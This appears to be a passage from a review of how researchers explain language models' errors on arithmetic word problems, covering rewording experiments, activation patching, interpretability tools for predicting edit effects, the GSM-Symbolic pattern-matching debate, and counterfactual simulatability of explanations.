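A clear gap between selected and random heads can also depend on how the heads are edited. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an experiment that made a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, the selected heads worked much better than random ones. When they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 heads they tried one at a time, 5 could each make the model about as truthful as retraining the whole model did. Doubling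 a head is a much cruder edit than these, so the 32-point gap remains informative, but it doesn't prove that a repair could work only in the selected heads.

The Arabic study is the closest parallel for changes of wording. Abo Mokh and colleagues took problems that a Gemma 4 model got right with one set of names and numerals and wrong with the other, and patched the changed words. At the best layer, 54.7% of patched runs gave the right answer. Patching the changed words with values from a different problem gave 52.3%, and patching an unrelated part of the text gave 35.7%. The location of the patch seems to matter, but its specific content hardly does. Something general about the changed words, such as whether the names are foreign or local, could explain the result as well as any particular name.

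Many of those differences may also have been near ties. When Abo Mokh and colleagues let the models sample their answers, repeating the same wording changed whether the answer was right in about 7.5% of cases on average, and changing the names and numerals did so in about 9%.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) also reports that values from another problem can help. The study used 32 SVAMP problems and copied values from runs in which the model had written a chain of thought. Values from the same problem had the largest effect, those from a different problem had a weaker one, and random numbers didn't reproduce the improvement. The random numbers rule out only the explanation that any interference would help. Values from another problem are a stricter control because they are realistic but have the wrong content.

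### Predicting which edits will matter

If measurements inside a model could predict which edit would change its answer, an analyst could use them to choose the sentence to reword. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with edits whose effects they had already measured using CHIVE. They gave a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and a description of an edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change how often Gemma showed a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points.

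Opus made its predictions either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading Gemma's internal values. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about those values. A natural-language autoencoder describes in words the vector at a chosen token. A sparse autoencoder breaks the vector into a list of features, each with a short label.

Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks an edit that matters above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors on the same 1,294 claims about edits.

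| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B and when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more or fewer tool uses.

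The tools did influence the predictors, but in unhelpful ways. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't matter and fell from 73% to 63% on those that did. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

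In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, and chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing it. The tool's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that the default wouldn't matter. Opus had answered correctly without the tool.

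The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret or an unusual habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a secret stands out because it appears inside the model but not in the prompt. In a word problem, by contrast, the analyst can already see the misleading sentence but still has to find the link between it and the error.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other methods that change the model's internal values, because these could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess. Their finding is therefore not evidence against patching. They also don't know how high a score is achievable, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. All three tools read activations, so methods that examine a model's weights or circuits might do better.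 The results could also differ for word problems.

They also acknowledge that anyone who can run the model doesn't need to predict an edit's effect. For a word problem with a few sentences, trying each rewording is quick and gives a direct answer. The scores of about 0.8 without any tool are still useful for longer texts, because they suggest that a strong language model can often pick out promising edits just by reading the problem and the wrong solution, leaving fewer rewordings to run.

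## What a repaired answer shows about the solver's reasoning

Suppose the solver adds when the orchard problem has its original second sentence and subtracts when it has the new one. Suppose also that people who each read one version agree that the answer is 11, and that control rewordings leave the error in place. The analyst can then conclude that, for this solver and this problem, using the old wording rather than the new one caused the wrong equation. If the solver is a language model that samples its answers, the conclusion is about how often it makes the error.

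A repaired answer shows only that the original wording mattered compared with its replacement, and a different replacement can give a different result. In the programming example from Karvonen and colleagues, renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` nearly eliminated Gemma's error, but renaming them to `upper` and `lower` didn't. Most claims people want to make about a repair go further than this and need more evidence.

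### Errors with more than one cause

A repaired answer doesn't show that the reworded sentence was the only cause of the error. Suppose that the planting in the orchard problem's second sentence and the words "in total" in its third both make a solver more likely to add. The table gives invented log ratios for two such solvers. A negative value again means that the solver subtracts, which is correct.

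| Sentences reworded | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Second | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Third | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Both | −0.45 | −0.15 |

Rewording either the second or the third sentence repairs solver A's error, so the error depended on both original wordings. An analyst who tried only one of these edits would have found a real cause, but not the only one. Solver B keeps adding after either edit and subtracts only when both sentences change, so either original wording was enough to sustain its error.

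Counting repairs is therefore a poor way to divide the blame. Each sentence would be responsible for 100% of solver A's error and 0% of solver B's. The log ratios are more useful because they also show whether the effect of one edit depends on the other:

$$I = L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{second}} - L_{\text{third}} + L_{\text{none}}$$

Here $L$ is the log ratio after each edit. $I$ is 0 for both solvers, so the effects of the two edits add up, and the solvers behave differently mainly because solver A's log ratio started closer to 0. An $I$ well away from 0 would mean that the sentences interact, for instance because "in total" misleads the solver only when the text has just mentioned planting.

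Other causes are easy to overlook even in a thorough investigation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or to omit important causes, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

### When a rewording fails

A failed rewording doesn't show that the sentence was harmless either. The second sentence did push solver B towards addition, but the error remained because of the third. The new wording may also preserve whatever misled the solver, as "upper" and "lower" did, or create a new difficulty. Sometimes the edit corrects the suspect step, but the solver then makes an unrelated mistake, such as multiplying 220 by 20. The answer is still wrong, so the analyst has to compare the equations to notice the improvement.

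The evidence that the sentence's wording did not mislead the solver is stronger if several quite different rewordings barely change the log ratio, both before and after the analyst rewords the other suspect sentences. The solver's mistake may still be that it ignores the sentence. A solver that ignores the second sentence and computes 255 ÷ 20 will do so however clearly that sentence is written.

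### Misreading or faulty reasoning

Jie and colleagues take their repair as a sign of an important connection between solving word problems and reading comprehension, which educational psychologists have also studied. There is a good case for calling the orchard error a misreading, because the edit left the quantities, the question and the required calculation unchanged. The solver had already chosen the right two numbers, and it could evidently choose subtraction, since it did so with the new sentence. Cummins and colleagues explained many of the errors children make in the same way.

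But the new sentence also removed some of the reasoning, because the solver no longer had to work backwards. The change would have helped just as much if the solver had represented the original situation correctly but failed to reverse the addition.

The question is difficult partly because researchers define reasoning differently. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into translating the text into operations and carrying those operations out, and count only the translation as reasoning. By that definition, the orchard error is a reasoning error even if it came from misreading a sentence. Jie and colleagues' interpretation requires a finer distinction between understanding the sentence and deciding what to do with it.

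A rewording can test that distinction if it clarifies the situation without reversing the addition. One possibility is "The orchard doesn't have as many pear trees as apple trees. Planting another 35 pear trees would make the two numbers equal." If this repairs the error, a clearer description was enough. If it fails and "35 fewer" succeeds, the solver more likely has trouble working backwards.

The analyst can also ask a language model, in a separate run, whether there are more apple trees or pear trees. A model that answers "apple trees" but still computes 255 + 35 has probably interpreted the comparison correctly and chosen the wrong operation. This evidence is indirect, because the model may process the text differently when asked a direct question. Qu and Gomes found internal evidence of the same kind of failure when they traced errors caused by irrelevant clauses to the stage where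 the model chooses operations.

No one has run these tests on the orchard problem. The published repair shows that the solver failed to derive the right operation from the original sentence, but it is consistent with both explanations of that failure.

### Why some edits have to change the answer

Answer-preserving rewordings can miss a solver's failure to use what a sentence means. A solver that ignores the relation between the two kinds of tree and always subtracts will give 11 for every rewording of the orchard problem. It will look robust, but it would also give 11 if the sentence were changed to mean something else.

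Patel and colleagues showed how well such habits can work. They replaced the component of a Seq2Seq solver that processes words in sequence with one that handles each word separately, so the solver had no information about word order. It still reached 77.9% accuracy on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. As it wrote an equation, it assigned a weight to each word of the problem and usually relied on a single word.

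In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The solver relied entirely on the word "every" and correctly gave 3 × 8 = 24. Patel and colleagues then changed the problem to say that John delivers 24 letters in all and to ask how many houses he visits. The correct calculation is 24 ÷ 3 = 8, but the solver still relied on "every" and gave 3 × 24 = 72. A rewording that kept both this word and the original answer would probably not have revealed this reliance.

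Another of their examples shows how a repair can make a solver seem more capable than it is. A box holds 10 apples, of which 6 are red and "the rest are green", and the solver correctly subtracts to find the 4 green ones. When the text instead says that "each apple is either red or green", the answer is still 4, but the solver divides 10 by 6. An analyst who reworded the second version into the first would have removed the error and been right to suspect "each". But the solver wouldn't have understood the new sentence any better, because it can't distinguish word order. The repair identifies something that misled the solver but doesn't show how the solver gets a problem right.

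Patel and colleagues argue that a solver this crude can score well on the existing collections, not that ordinary solvers rely on single words in this way. They therefore made SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems, by varying 100 simple ones. Some variations change the question or the facts, while others reorder the text or add irrelevant information. The restricted solver got 18.3% of the SVAMP problems right, compared with 11.7% for always using the most common equation pattern. The best ordinary solver they tested, Graph2Tree, got 43.8%.

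Jie and colleagues' solver also did much worse on SVAMP, with 47.3% accuracy compared with 92.0% on MAWPS. Larger language models later raised the SVAMP accuracy to 63.6%. Irrelevant quantities explain part of the difficulty, since the solver got 63.6% of problems right when the gold expression used every number in the text and 27.0% when it didn't.

A solver's average accuracy on altered problems can still hide large differences between kinds of alteration. Some SVAMP variations swap what the text gives and what it asks for, as in the letters problem. Patel and colleagues report that Graph2Tree's accuracy fell by 10.2 points when they left these out, which implies that it solved about 74% of them and only 34% of the others. They attribute this to the swapped problems' resemblance to the training data. A solver can therefore get an altered problem right because it looks familiar, so the original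 and altered versions need a joint score.

For the orchard problem, rows of 10 trees make both answers whole numbers. If there are 35 fewer pear trees than apple trees, there are 220 pear trees and 22 rows. If there are 35 more, there are 290 pear trees and 29 rows. A solver has to get both right, so one that always subtracts fails. A solver that only follows the cue word can still pass, so the analyst should also state the comparison the other way round, starting with the apple trees.

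| Second sentence | Correct answer | Always subtracts | Follows the cue word |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 35 fewer pear trees than apple trees. | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| There are 35 more pear trees than apple trees. | 29 | 22 | 29 |
| There are 35 more apple trees than pear trees. | 22 | 22 | 29 |
| There are 35 fewer apple trees than pear trees. | 29 | 22 | 22 |

Only a solver that uses both the cue word and the direction of the comparison can reliably get all four right. A solver that chose between addition and subtraction at random would get all four right about 6% of the time.

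The type of answer-changing edit also matters. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test on school problems that models had solved without writing any reasoning first. Each problem was paraphrased in one new version and had a single number changed in another. A model that had memorised the answer might get the paraphrase right but repeat the old answer when the number changed. Changing a number can therefore reveal a memorised answer, but it keeps the form of the equation. Replacing "fewer" with "more" changes that form, so it can also reveal a memorised equation.

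Much stronger models sometimes reuse an old method as well. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Both versions had new answers, but the original method still worked for only one of them. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the versions that kept the method and 78.5% of those that needed a new one. Some of that drop must come from harder mathematics. After reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that applying the old method or assumptions caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough because they rest on so few errors.

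In one of the problems, three of ten people at a round table give presentations, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The altered version also requires the second presenter to sit between the first and third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered version in half of 20 attempts. About 30% of its errors came from using the original condition, and the rest were other mistakes, even though the problem was chosen to illustrate this kind of error.

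A model might also repeat the old answer because it treats the edit as a typo. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) considers this possibility for elementary problems with slightly altered conditions, on which accuracy often fell by more than 50%. When the models were told that the problem contained no mistakes and that they should answer it literally, they regained only some of the lost accuracy. This explanation is less likely for the orchard twins, because neither version looks like a mistake.

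The next table combines these tests with the earlier ones, assuming the analyst has checked the correct answer to every version and run suitable controls.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One rewording repairs the error. | The old wording made the difference, compared with the new one. | whether other sentences contributed |
| Rewording either of two sentences repairs it. | The error depended on both original wordings. | whether the sentences interact or their effects simply add up |
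| Only rewording both sentences repairs it. | Either original wording could sustain the error. | the same |
| Varied rewordings of a sentence have almost no effect. | The wording of that sentence probably didn't matter. | whether the solver used the sentence at all |
| Every rewording gives the right answer, but the answer-changing twin gets the old equation. | The solver isn't using the changed relation properly. | whether it ignores the relation or misreads it |
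| All four comparisons are right. | The solver uses the cue word and the direction in this problem. | whether it does so in other stories |

### The dispute over pattern matching

Many people take sensitivity to wording as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* makes the best-known argument for this view. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy varied even when only the names in a problem changed, which they wouldn't expect from a grade-school student who understood the mathematics. They suggest that models search what they learned from their training data for similar problems and solution steps, which would be more abstract than repeating memorised text but would still fall short of formal reasoning.

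The strongest evidence in GSM-Symbolic comes from irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Some models did no better when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause.

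Ivanova and colleagues reply that the variation between versions is unsurprising. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100p(1-p)}$. That is about 2 points when $p$ is 0.95 and 5 points when $p$ is 0.6, so scores vary more on harder problems even if the model works the same way. Mirzadeh and colleagues had interpreted this increase in variation as a sign that pattern matching was becoming harder. Ivanova and colleagues add that people also make mistakes when the numbers or names change. Neither group tested people on these problems, so both are assuming what a student would do.

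Arithmetic could also explain some of the lower scores. In the one template that *GSM-Symbolic* prints in full, the new numbers are mostly larger than the originals. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with these numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but one template isn't enough to show that arithmetic caused most of the drop.

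Długosz and colleagues looked for separate causes in the eight models whose accuracy had fallen significantly by keeping the problems the same and changing the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Gemma 2B's drop was no longer significant when the examples listed the known quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble tracking what each number referred to. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. They present these explanations as hypotheses, and they can't rule out that some models are just very sensitive to the format.

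None of this explains why irrelevant clauses lowered the accuracy of all 25 models in the original work, an effect Długosz and colleagues didn't study. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) challenges that evidence. The rerun tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 new problems, each with a clause that Opus had supplied. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those problems the three models' accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

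In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's shots had later counted for two points instead of three, which could well change the total. In an accepted one, four of the boys in a group had sisters among the girls. The post argues that the models' inference was reasonable, because people don't usually mention a number in a problem unless it matters.

This is a serious objection, but the filter may have removed some real errors along with the ambiguity. GPT-5.5 could find a clause ambiguous for the same reason that another language model acts on it. Claude Opus accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero, but the two judges could share a bias. Human judges would be a better check. The kiwi problem doesn't seem ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. In Qu and Gomes's experiment, distracting clauses also caused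 more errors than neutral ones containing the same number.

Qu and Gomes interpret their results as reconciling the two views. If they are right, a model can have an orderly procedure for solving word problems and still be easily misled.

Wording strongly affected the children in Hudson's study and the undergraduates in Lewis and Mayer's, but few would conclude that they couldn't reason. Sensitivity to wording is therefore weak evidence that a solver isn't reasoning, unless someone can also identify the pattern it is following.

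Patel and colleagues could identify the specific pattern their restricted solver followed, which was to multiply when the text contained "every". For most language models, "pattern matching" is a much vaguer description. A solver that subtracts after the word "fewer" follows a narrow pattern. One that subtracts whenever a text implies that the unknown quantity is smaller by a known amount also follows a pattern, and so does a pupil who has learned subtraction. These patterns differ in how many new wordings and stories they cover.

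### Predicting edits that nobody has tried

A good explanation of an error should therefore help us predict what the solver will do after other edits. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. Someone who accepts the explanation would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation was a poor guide to the model's behavior, regardless of whether it is true of birds.

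Chen and colleagues measure this with two quantities. If $C$ is the set of new questions for which the explanation implies an answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } C \text{ with the predicted answer}}{\text{number of questions in } C}.$$

Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C$. An explanation that covers only near copies of the original question scores low on generality even if all its predictions are right.

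On yes/no questions that required several facts, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations had a precision of about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Writing the explanation before the answer instead of after it made little difference. When the researchers had a model defend an answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so precision can be used to detect bad explanations. The explanations that people found more plausible weren't more precise, so human ratings can't replace this measure.

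In the orchard case, the analyst supplies the explanation, but the test is the same. Suppose the analyst writes 20 new versions, the explanation implies an equation for 16 of them, and the solver produces that equation in 14. Precision is 14/16, or 87.5%. This is less impressive if the solver gets 14 of the 16 right anyway, because always predicting a correct equation would score equally well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) accounts for this by having people predict a model's behaviour first without its explanation and then with it, and measuring the improvement.

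An analyst can also ask a language model why it made an error, but the answer needs the same test. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether particular edits would change their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own workings. When the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

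Jie and colleagues suggest that the second sentence may be challenging for the solver to process. This explanation is hard to test because it implies almost nothing about how the solver would handle other sentences. A more specific explanation would be that the solver can't undo an addition. If so, it should also fail a problem that asks how many stamps Mia has now, given that she would have as many as Leo if she bought another 12. It should succeed if the problem is reworded to state that Leo has 12 more stamps than Mia. If the solver is following cue words instead, it should add in both cases and get both wrong, so the second version would show which explanation predicts better.
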